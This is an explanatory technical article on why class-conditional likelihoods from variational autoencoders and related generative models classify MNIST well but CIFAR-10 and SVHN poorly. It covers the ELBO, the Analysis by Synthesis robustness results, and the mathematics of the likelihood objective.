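# Why variational autoencoder class-conditional likelihoods fail on complex image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN

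## How a variational autoencoder can classify images

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns to produce images like those in its training set and can estimate how probable a given image is. To build a classifier, one trains a separate VAE on the images of each class, then assigns each new image to the class whose VAE gives it the highest estimated likelihood. On MNIST, a small, standard test set of handwritten digits, this method gave accurate classifiers that were unusually hard to fool. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers), it had low accuracy and gave high likelihoods to images unlike the training data and to meaningless blends of two images.

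### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most image classifiers are discriminative. They learn to predict the label y from the image x directly, and their output is p(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. Nothing in them describes what images look like. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction: it models the images of each class, which gives a class-conditional likelihood p(x|y), the probability density of image x if its class is y. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for the label:

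p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common class y is. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable, and people usually write p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y). If the classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest likelihood p(x|y).

In practice, likelihoods are usually compared as logarithms. Suppose a model gives an image a log-likelihood of −1,000 as a cat and −1,003 as a dog. If the classes are equally common, the odds are e³, about 20 to 1, in favour of cat. The odds would be the same at −5,000 and −5,003, although the image would fit both classes far worse. The label therefore depends only on the difference between classes, while the absolute level carries information about whether the image resembles the training data at all. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) emphasise this in *Are Generative Classifiers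 More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, because a generative classifier's score for each class has a definite meaning. It is the log-probability of the image and that label occurring together, and users can inspect it before trusting the label.

Generative classifiers are much older than deep learning. The best-known one, naive Bayes, treats pixels as independent of each other once the class is known. A VAE drops this assumption, which describes images poorly because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

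### From latent codes to a likelihood

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. In this model, each image arises from a short vector z, the latent code, drawn from a simple distribution p(z) called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network, the decoder, maps z to a distribution over images, p(x|z). To make a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

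To find the likelihood of an existing image, one has to average over every code that might have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With a neural network inside the integral there is no formula for the answer, and drawing codes at random is wasteful because very few of them decode to anything close to the image in question. Kingma and Welling therefore added another network, the encoder. Given an image, it outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes likely to have produced it, typically a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each coordinate of z. One can rewrite the integral as an average over the encoder's codes and then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The result is

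log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over codes drawn from the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero only when the two coincide. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it is the quantity that a VAE maximises during training.

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The KL term penalises codes that are far from the prior. Without it, the network could memorise its training images by giving each one a separate region of the code space. When the encoder and prior are both Gaussian, the KL term has an exact formula, ½ Σ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²), summed over the coordinates of the code, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. The reconstruction term needs random draws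 of z, which Kingma and Welling write as z = m + s·ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, so that gradients can pass through m and s during training. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

The ELBO falls short of the true log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image. A classifier that compares ELBOs therefore compares likelihoods only up to this gap, which may differ from class to class.

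People commonly make a VAE depend on the class either by training a separate VAE for every class or by training a single model that includes the label among its variables. Li and colleagues take the second approach and estimate each class's likelihood from ten codes sampled from the encoder, weighting each code by its probability under the model relative to its probability under the encoder.

### What a Gaussian decoder measures

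The decoder has to output a distribution over images, and the usual choice for real-valued pixels is a Gaussian centred on a predicted image μ(z), with the same variance σ² for every pixel. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, the log-likelihood of an image given its code is then

log p(x|z) = −‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²) + C

The numerator is the squared pixel error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real and predicted pixel values. The constant C depends only on σ and the number of pixels, so it cancels when comparing classes if they all share the same σ. The comparison then favors the class whose decoder reconstructs the image with the smallest squared pixel error, corrected by the KL term.

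Many practitioners fix the variance, for instance at 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes. The value chosen can greatly change the odds between classes, even when the reconstructions stay the same. For example, if an image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, one class's decoder might have a root mean square error of 0.10 per pixel and another's 0.11. Summed over the image, the squared errors are 7.84 and about 9.49. With σ = 1, the gap in log-likelihood is 0.82, which means odds of a little over 2 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the gap is 82, and the odds exceed 10³⁵ to 1. The variance also acts as a weighting parameter between the KL term and the pixel error, as *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) describes.

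### Analysis by Synthesis

The best-known classifier of this kind is Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which Schott, Rauber and colleagues presented in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). They designed it to resist adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. A change that people can barely see often switches the label that an ordinary network assigns.

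ABS has ten VAEs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each is trained only on images of its own digit and uses a code of eight numbers. The encoder is used only in training. Schott and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could fool the encoder, since it is itself a neural network, so at test time they search for a good code directly. For each class they try 8,000 random codes, keep the one with the highest score, and improve it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score is the ELBO evaluated at a single code instead of averaged over codes. It equals the negative squared pixel error divided by 2σ², minus a penalty that grows as the code moves away from the centre of the prior. For ten classes, the search takes 80,000 random codes and 500 gradient steps per image.

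The search leaves one score ℓ per class. An ordinary softmax would exponentiate these scores and divide each by the total, and on strange inputs this goes wrong. If the two best scores are −50 and −60, the image fits neither class, yet the softmax reports odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. ABS instead uses

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

with a scale α and a small positive offset η. When at least one class explains the image well, its exponential dwarfs η and the formula behaves like a normal softmax. When every class explains it badly, all the exponentials become negligible beside η, and each of the ten classes ends up with a probability near one tenth. Schott and colleagues fitted α to the labels and chose η so that the median confidence on clean test images was 0.9. Their value of η was 0.000039, which means that confidence flattens out once all the scaled scores lie well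 below −10.

A variant called Binary ABS first turns each pixel either black or white, then multiplies each class's score by a fitted factor between 0.96 and 1.06.

### Why small changes to the pixels have a limited effect

The argument that ABS is robust rests on its squared-error formula. The ABS score depends on the distance between the image and the images the decoders can produce, and a small change to the pixels changes that distance by no more than the size of the change. The score therefore can't change abruptly, whereas a discriminative network's output can, because ordinary training doesn't prevent it.

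Let r be the distance from an image to its reconstruction by the correct class, and d the distance from the image to the nearest image that a wrong class's decoder can produce. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance ε, the correct reconstruction is at most r + ε away, and any image from a wrong class's decoder is at least d − ε away. If we ignore the KL terms, the label cannot change unless ε is at least (d − r)/2. With r = 3 and d = 5, for example, the attacker must shift the image by at least 1. Schott and colleagues derive a separate bound for each image that includes the KL terms.

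The size of the protection equals the gap between d and r. The protection works only if the decoders for the wrong classes reconstruct the image clearly worse than the decoder for the correct class does.

The average bound over the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, measured in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had earlier guaranteed an average of 0.48 for a network with 99% accuracy. The ABS figure assumes that the search finds the closest image each decoder can produce. If the search misses that image, it overstates d and the bound is too large, though Schott and colleagues think this rarely matters because the code is so short and the search uses so many starting points.

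### Results on MNIST

A lower bound is a size of change below which no attack can succeed. To measure what attacks actually achieve, Schott and colleagues ran many of them and recorded the smallest successful change for each image. Their comparison included an ordinary convolutional network, the same network with black-and-white input, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the adversarially trained network of Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Madry's network had been trained on images altered to fool it and was the strongest defence of the time. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the median size of the smallest successful change, so higher is better for both. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

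| Model | Clean accuracy | Median L2 | Median L∞ | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, binary input | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

ABS is almost as accurate as the ordinary network, and fooling it takes about twice as large an L2 change. Flipping about five pixels from black to white produces an L2 change of 2.3. With changes of up to 1.5 allowed, ABS still classified 80% of images correctly, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network and 8% for the ordinary one.

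In the L∞ column, plain ABS does worse than the adversarially trained network. When every pixel may change by up to 0.3, its accuracy falls to 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Binary ABS has the best median, but binarizing the input also raises the ordinary network's median from 0.08 to 0.34. Much of Binary ABS's gain therefore probably comes from MNIST's pixels already being nearly black or white, and has little to do with modelling the digits.

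ABS may also be less robust than these results suggest, because an untested attack might succeed where others failed. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search inside ABS may make it look more robust than it is, since it prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients. To get around this, they estimated gradients numerically. They also designed an attack specifically against ABS that moves an image step by step towards the best reconstruction by a wrong class. The figure of 2.3 already reflects the most successful attack on each image.

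Two further observations made it look as if ABS had learned something about digits. The altered images that fooled it often looked to people like a cross between the original digit and the one ABS mistook it for, whereas those that fooled the ordinary network looked unchanged. And when Schott and colleagues adjusted random noise to push the confidence in one label above 90%, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, while ABS did not.

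Like ABS, the method in *Classification by Re-generation* (Rezaeifar, Taran and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) succeeded with one VAE per class. It reconstructed each test image 300 times with every VAE and chose the class with the smallest reconstruction error. It reached 98.27% accuracy on MNIST with small, plain networks, and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format.

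### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

How much of this carries over depends on the MNIST images, which are very simple. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each with 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 values. Every digit fits in a 20-by-20 box and is centred by its centre of mass on an empty background. Images within a class differ in handwriting, such as slant, stroke width and an occasional loop, and a code of eight numbers can capture most of that variation.

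CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each image as 3,072 values, 1,024 for each of red, green and blue. Backgrounds vary widely and often fill much of the picture. The students who labelled the images accepted objects that were partly hidden or seen from odd angles, so two cats may share no colour, pose or outline. A white cat on snow is closer in pixel values to a white dog on snow than to a black cat on a sofa.

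SVHN has the same ten classes as MNIST and the same format as CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels in colour. It contains 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and another 531,131 easier digits. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) took them from Google Street View, and in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* they stress the blur and the variation in font, colour and lighting. They found that converting the images to black and white usually failed to separate the digit from the wall or sign behind it, so this step, which helps Binary ABS on MNIST, is of little use on SVHN. People still read 98% of the digits correctly.

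Schott and colleagues knew that changing datasets would be hard. They reported only 54% accuracy in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment and expected better generative models to help.

### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually compare likelihoods on colour images in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need.

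A pixel value has 256 possible levels, so a model that gives every level equal probability needs 8 bits per value. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for its best model, an autoregressive model that predicts pixels one after another and so gives an exact likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this comes to 9,216 bits per image, compared with 24,576 uncompressed.

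Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model that outputs a continuous density, such as a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density on those values. Adding uniform noise one level wide to the pixels prevents this and makes the results comparable with those of discrete models. A VAE's negative log-likelihood is normally estimated from the ELBO, so the true value may be somewhat lower.

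### Three hopes

The most obvious hope for such classifiers was that they would be accurate. If the model of each class is good enough, Bayes' rule gives the best possible label. On MNIST, their accuracy was a tenth of a percentage point lower than an ordinary network's.

People also hoped that these classifiers could reject images that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. Li and colleagues proposed rejecting any image whose log p(x) falls below a threshold, which requires no extra model because the classifier has already computed the likelihoods. Rezaeifar and colleagues had some early success with a different rule, which rejects an image when the two best classes reconstruct it about equally well. Trained on MNIST digits and shown clothing from Fashion-MNIST, their classifier rejected between 93% and 98% of the clothing images, depending on the threshold, but it also rejected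 5% to 11% of the MNIST test digits that it had classified correctly. Because that rule uses the difference between classes, these results are little evidence of whether the likelihood itself is low on unfamiliar images.

Class-conditional likelihoods might still help identify images that fall between classes. Li and colleagues assume that the images of each class lie on a separate thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. If an attacker alters an image of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog, they argue, either the image has become truly ambiguous or a perfect model would give it an unusually low likelihood as a dog. The same reasoning should apply to an interpolation, which is a pixel-by-pixel weighted average of two real images. An equal blend of a cat and a dog looks like a double exposure and belongs to neither class, so a model that had learned what cats and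 dogs look like should give it a low likelihood as either.

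## Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reports 92.58% there for a ResNet-56, a standard discriminative network. The best discriminative networks now exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and reach about 99% on SVHN. Most classifiers that choose the label by likelihood alone have scored about 60% or less on CIFAR-10. The early studies did not test on SVHN, and the SVHN accuracy of ABS comes from later work that modified ABS.

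The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a score near 55% has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. That is tiny compared with the gap to discriminative networks, but it means 54% and 56% are nearly the same result, especially when the models also differ in size and training.

### One VAE per class

The 54% accuracy that Schott and colleagues reported for ABS is hard to interpret because they mention it only in passing, without giving the size of the networks, the length of the latent code or the effort spent on the search. They took it as a sign that the simple version of ABS does not scale to more complex images.

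Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) ran a similar experiment with a full protocol in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*. They wanted networks that learn new classes one after another without forgetting the old ones. Separate VAEs suit this problem because training the VAE for ships doesn't change the one for cats. They trained ten VAEs from scratch on CIFAR-10, each with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance 1, using 5,000 steps for each pair of classes and batches of 256 images. The networks were fairly small because the ten VAEs together had to match the parameter count of a competing method.

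This classifier averaged 56.03% accuracy over ten runs. A slimmed-down ResNet18, trained discriminatively on all ten classes at once, scored 82.07%. On MNIST the two scored 93.79% and 98.23%, a gap of about 4 points rather than 26.

Van de Ven and colleagues also tested a much simpler generative classifier, which models each class as a single Gaussian over the raw pixels, with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. It scored 38.35% on CIFAR-10, about 18 points below the VAEs, which shows that the VAEs had still learned something useful.

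### Estimating the likelihood by importance sampling

A VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, so part of the gap might come from poor estimates of p(x|y). Van de Ven and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling, as Li and colleagues had done in their classifier, which they call deep Bayes. For each class y, the encoder proposes K codes z₁, …, z_K, and the estimate is

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x, z_k, y) / q(z_k|x, y)

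The numerator is the model's joint density for the image, the code and the label. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder sampling some codes far more often than others. When the classes are equally common, comparing p(x, y) across classes is the same as comparing p(x|y).

The estimate is right on average for any K, but its logarithm tends to be too low. With K = 1, the logarithm is a one-sample estimate of the ELBO, and the shortfall shrinks as K grows. Suppose two codes give log-ratios of −1,000 and −1,010. The ELBO averages the logarithms, which gives −1,005. Importance sampling averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, which gives about −1,000.7. The better code almost entirely determines this result, so extra samples help mainly by finding a better code.

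Van de Ven and colleagues measured how much this matters for accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Codes sampled per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.86% |
| 10 | 54.64% |
| 100 | 55.43% |
| 1,000 | 55.83% |
| 10,000 | 56.03% |

Going from one code to ten adds almost 4 points, and the next 9,990 codes add only 1.4, so too few samples can't explain most of the 26-point gap. The estimates could still be distorted if the encoder consistently misses the best codes, because drawing more samples from it would help very little. Extra sampling also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 codes for each of ten classes, the decoders must run 100,000 times per image. The computation needed by any generative classifier grows in proportion to the number of classes, according to *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025).

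### Deep Bayes

Deep Bayes comes in several versions, which differ in how the code, label and image depend on each other. Two of them, GFZ and GFY, give the decoder both the code and the label:

- GFZ: p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)
- GFY: p(x, z, y) = p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)

In GFZ the label depends on the code. This dependence is reversed in GFY, the group in which Li and colleagues place ABS. In two "bottleneck" versions, GBZ and GBY, the decoder does not receive the label, so any class information has to pass through the code.

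All of these models did well on MNIST, but GFZ and GFY both stayed under 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report this only in a footnote, without exact figures. They then switched to the easier task of telling airplanes from frogs, using 128-dimensional latent codes and 2,000 test images. GFZ scored 91.60%, GFY 91.20%, GBY 90.65% and GBZ 89.35%.

These figures are much higher, but guessing already gives 50% on this task. The two classes are also probably among the easiest to separate by colour, since many airplanes appear against the sky and few frogs do. Even GFZ made almost three times as many mistakes as a discriminative Bayesian neural network with twice as many channels, which scored 97.00%.

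To handle all ten classes, Li and colleagues combined deep Bayes with VGG16, a discriminative convolutional network already trained to classify CIFAR-10 with 93.59% accuracy. They fed VGG16's internal features φ(x) to the VAE-based classifiers instead of pixels. They tried two generative models and one discriminative model, each with features from two layers. The six combinations scored between 88.33% and 93.49%, so none beat VGG16 alone.

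Van de Ven and colleagues found a similar result on two other datasets, where their VAEs modelled features from a pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the VAEs scored 49.55%, against 54.08% for discriminative training on the same features. On CORe50, a set of frames from short videos of objects, the VAEs scored 70.81% and discriminative training scored 71.85%. These gaps of about 4.5 and 1.0 points are far smaller than the 26-point gap on CIFAR-10 pixels.

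Bayes' rule with VAEs can therefore classify colour photographs fairly well once another network has extracted suitable features. This gives little support to the original idea, because the VAEs then model the likelihood of features rather than images. VGG16 learned to keep the information that separates the ten classes, but its training did not require it to keep the rest, so an image that looks nothing like a cat can still have the features of one.

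*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that deep Bayes was much less robust than Li and colleagues had reported.

### Glow, and the price of a classification loss

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models compute likelihoods exactly, which removes the uncertainty about the VAE's bound. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained one of each on CIFAR-10.

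Their flow was a version of Glow. It turns an image x into a vector z through a series of invertible steps, and the likelihood is

log p(x|y) = log p(z|y) + log |det J|

The Jacobian term, log |det J|, accounts for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. All classes share the same steps, so this term is identical for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. The label therefore depends only on which class's Gaussian, p(z|y), fits z best.

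Fetaya and colleagues trained this model for 150 epochs on randomly cropped and mirrored images. With likelihood as the only objective, it reached 56.8% accuracy, close to the VAEs of van de Ven and colleagues. They then added a classification loss and minimised

−log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying through by D shows how strong this addition is: the classification term counts 3,072 times for every unit of log-likelihood. They also tried a "split prior", which sets aside a small part of z to serve as class scores and models the rest separately, so that the classification loss acts mainly on a few coordinates.

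For PixelCNN++, they used a similar loss with the classification term weighted another thousand times more heavily. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results (lower bits per dimension is better).

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow | With classification loss | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Glow, split prior | With classification loss | 84.0% | 3.53 |
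| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood only | 25.48% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | With classification loss | 85.78% | 3.34 |

For Glow, adding the classification loss cuts the error rate from 43.2% to 16.8% but worsens the likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image. For PixelCNN++, it raises accuracy by 60 points but worsens the likelihood by 0.29 bits per dimension, or about 890 bits per image. The much heavier weight on classification in PixelCNN++ may be one reason its likelihood worsens more. Fetaya and colleagues padded the images for Glow with channels of random noise, so Glow's bits per dimension are not exactly comparable with those of other models, though the three Glow rows can be compared with each other.

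The same trade-off appears on MNIST, where the classification loss raised Glow's accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0% and its bits per dimension from 0.95 to 1.10. The split prior improved on both of the latter results, with 99.3% accuracy and 1.00 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussians with distributions less sensitive to outliers and allowing for a small chance that each label is wrong, but neither helped much.

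The trade-off between likelihood and accuracy may be avoidable. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) describes it as a common finding and cites a related result for VAEs on MNIST, where longer codes raised the likelihood but lowered accuracy and robustness. Yet the paper's own score-based model, a relative of diffusion models, achieved the best accuracy and the best likelihood among generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 at the time.

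### Why PixelCNN++ scored both 25% and 72%

Li and colleagues also tested a class-conditional PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. It reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 25.48% for the likelihood-trained model of Fetaya and colleagues, most likely because the two models used the label differently.

*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) predicts each pixel's value with a mixture of bell-shaped curves called logistic distributions, usually ten. Fetaya and colleagues assigned one curve to each of the ten classes, so each class has a single curve instead of a mixture of ten. The label only selects which curve to use, and the network processes the preceding pixels in the same way whether the label is cat or truck.

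A more common method feeds the label into the network's layers, where it can affect every stage of the computation. Li and colleagues do not describe how their PixelCNN++ used the label, but if they used this method, the label had far more influence on the predictions. They say the network was much deeper than their VAEs, which may explain part of the difference. Neither number represents the accuracy of PixelCNN++ in general.

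Ravuri and Vinyals applied Bayes' rule to the exact likelihoods of a class-conditional PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++, and got 60.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), which introduced that model, had found that conditioning on the class barely improved the likelihood of ImageNet photographs but made the generated images look much better.

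Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a ResNet-56 entirely on images generated by their PixelCNN. It reached 64.02% accuracy on real images, slightly higher than classifying with the PixelCNN's own likelihoods. By contrast, a discriminative network trained on CIFAR-10 images generated by the VAEs of van de Ven and colleagues reached 13.71%, compared with 56.03% for the VAEs' likelihoods. The quality of the images a model generates is therefore a poor guide to how well its likelihoods classify.

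### What accuracy cannot reveal about the cause

The models trained without an added classification loss, as far as their papers describe the training, differ in almost every respect:

| Model | Likelihood | How the class enters | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (Schott and colleagues) | Bound at the best code found | Separate VAE per class | 54% |
| VAEs (van de Ven and colleagues) | 10,000 sampled codes | Separate VAE per class | 56.03% |
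| GFZ and GFY (Li and colleagues) | 10 sampled codes | Label given to one shared VAE | Under 50% |
| Glow (Fetaya and colleagues) | Exact | One Gaussian per class | 56.8% |
| PixelCNN (Ravuri and Vinyals) | Exact | Label given to the network | 60.05% |
| PixelCNN++ (Fetaya and colleagues) | Exact | One output curve per class | 25.48% |
| PixelCNN++ (Li and colleagues) | Exact | Not described | 72.4% |

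Exact likelihoods don't guarantee high accuracy, so the VAE's bound can't fully explain the low scores across these families, though it could still contribute to the low scores of VAEs. An accuracy of 54% might result from blurry reconstructions, codes that are too short, a badly chosen variance, or an objective that gives the label too little weight. We can't tell these causes apart from accuracy alone, and the similar scores of ABS and Glow could have quite different causes.

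The closest thing here to a controlled comparison is Glow trained with and without the classification loss. Adding the loss to the version without the split prior raises accuracy by 26 points with the architecture unchanged, so that architecture can separate the classes far better than it does when trained on likelihood alone. This is good evidence that the training objective matters for Glow, but a VAE might not improve as much, because its decoder and short code could impose other limits.

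Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the likelihoods themselves are sensible, since the label depends only on the differences between the class likelihoods. In an extreme example from Ravuri and Vinyals, a model that produces realistic images half the time and pure noise the other half could still classify every real image perfectly, as long as the noise never resembles a real image. Even the Glow model with 84.0% accuracy might therefore assign a high likelihood to an image that belongs to no class.

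## Mathematical analysis of the likelihood objective

Glow's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26 points when only its training loss changed, so the usual loss is a plausible cause of poor classification. That loss is the negative log-likelihood of the training images and their labels, and the labels contribute very little to it.

### How much the label contributes

Maximum likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x, y) over images x and labels y. Fetaya and colleagues split this loss into the cost of the image and the cost of the label once the image is known:

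−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

Many models train on −log p(x|y) instead. The two losses differ only by log p(y), which is constant if the classes are equally common.

A model that ignores the label gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, so the label adds log C per image to the negative log-likelihood. A perfect predictor would add zero, so ignoring the label raises the negative log-likelihood by at most log C per image. For ten classes this is 2.30 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) or 3.32 bits.

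The likelihood-trained Glow needs 3.47 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 10,660 bits for an image of 3,072 values. The label's 3.32 bits are 0.03% of that, or 0.001 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report bits per dimension to two decimal places, so the label's contribution is smaller than the last reported digit. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* contains a similar calculation for 32-by-32 ImageNet images, where a label from 1,000 classes contributes about 0.003 bits per dimension.

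On MNIST, the same kind of Glow model needs 0.95 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues padded the digits to 32 by 32 pixels, so an image takes about 973 bits, and the label accounts for 0.34% of them. That share is still small, though eleven times the share on CIFAR-10, yet the model classifies 96.9% of the digits correctly. The label's small share therefore can't by itself explain why the method works on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10.

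Fetaya and colleagues also point out that a confident mistake can lower the likelihood far more than ignoring the label does. Suppose a model classifies 95% of images correctly with near certainty, but gives the true label a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ on the other 5%. Its average negative log-likelihood for the label is 2.5 nats, which is worse than the 2.3 nats of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. Training on likelihood can therefore favour a model that barely distinguishes the classes over one that is accurate but overconfident.

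This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to diffusion models. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), which uses standard training settings throughout, describes training them on a reweighted bound. The reweighting changes the total against which the label's contribution is measured.

### Why a small term can still matter

Most of those 10,660 bits are probably unavoidable, because photographs contain detail that no model can predict. The unavoidable bits have no effect on training. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training would minimise the label term too, however small it is.

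A model with limited capacity can gain much more likelihood from slightly better textures than from perfect knowledge of the classes. Salimans and colleagues report 2.92 bits per dimension for PixelCNN++, against 3.00 for the best earlier autoregressive model. The difference is about 246 bits per image, or 74 times as much as the label is worth.

Hybrid models provide a useful test. They add a separate label predictor to a flow that models the images, so they don't classify by comparing class-conditional likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, minimised

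−log p(y|x) − λ log p(x)

and got better results by giving the image term a smaller weight λ, which they relate to the very different dimensions of images and labels. But *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021) also reports results with λ = 1, the unweighted joint loss. Two flow architectures still reached 70.32% and 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although training had not fully converged. The imbalance makes it cheap to ignore the label, but it doesn't force a model to do so.

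*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation for the difference. Its flow maps each image to a point z in a latent space where each class has a Gaussian cluster. The label term pulls z towards the correct cluster and pushes it away from the others. The image term pulls z towards all the clusters, because an image near any of them has a high likelihood. When the two terms have equal weight, the forces from the wrong clusters cancel exactly, leaving only the pull towards the correct one, and the clusters tend to collapse together. In the hybrid flow of Nalisnick and colleagues, p(x) doesn't depend on class clusters, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

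Ardizzone and colleagues' flow reached only 38.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on class-conditional likelihood. It achieved 4.81 bits per dimension, compared with 4.80 for the same architecture trained without labels. Fixing the cluster centres apart raised accuracy to 59.96% and worsened the likelihood only slightly, to 4.83.

Maximizing class-conditional likelihood still indirectly encourages a model to separate the classes, because a probability density must integrate to one. Any probability that a model of cats assigns to other images reduces the amount it can assign to cats. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that class-conditional likelihood can also serve as a loss for an ordinary discriminative network, by rewriting it in terms of p(y|x) alone, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The difficulty is therefore specific to models that must also learn p(x).

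### Modelling error and the ratio between classes

If the class-conditional densities were exactly right, Bayes' rule would give the best possible classifier, no matter how little the label contributes to the loss. So when a classifier built from these densities does much worse than a discriminative network on the same images, the densities must contain errors.

Let p be the true density, q the model's density, and e_y(x) = log q(x|y) − log p(x|y) the model's error on image x for class y. Then

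log [q(x|cat) / q(x|dog)] = log [p(x|cat) / p(x|dog)] + e_cat(x) − e_dog(x)

Errors that affect both classes equally cancel, so only the difference between the classes' errors can change the label. Suppose an image is truly 22,000 times as probable under the cat class as under the dog class, a log-ratio of 10 nats. A relative error of 0.0033 nats per pixel value in favour of dogs, which is less than 0.005 bits per dimension, adds up to 10 nats over 3,072 values and cancels the evidence for cat.

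The errors add up this way only if they mostly have the same sign. If they were independent from one pixel value to the next, they would mostly cancel, and a typical total of 10 nats would require errors of about 0.18 nats per value, 55 times as much. But errors in image models are probably often systematic. For example, a model that slightly misestimates how much neighbouring pixels vary in smooth areas will make a similar error across a blue sky.

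Comparisons between models trained with and without labels suggest that errors of tens of nats are common. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) compares several flows this way, averaging the class-conditional models' likelihoods over all ten classes at test time. Perfect models would score the same with or without labels. On CIFAR-10, training with labels improved one version of the flow Real NVP by 66 nats per image and worsened a deeper version by 93. PixelCNN++ went from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per dimension when given the label, about 61 bits per image worse despite the extra information. Salimans and colleagues found that the class-conditional version was harder to keep from overfitting. These averages don't measure e_cat − e_dog directly, but they show that modelling errors can easily exceed the few nats of information a label provides.

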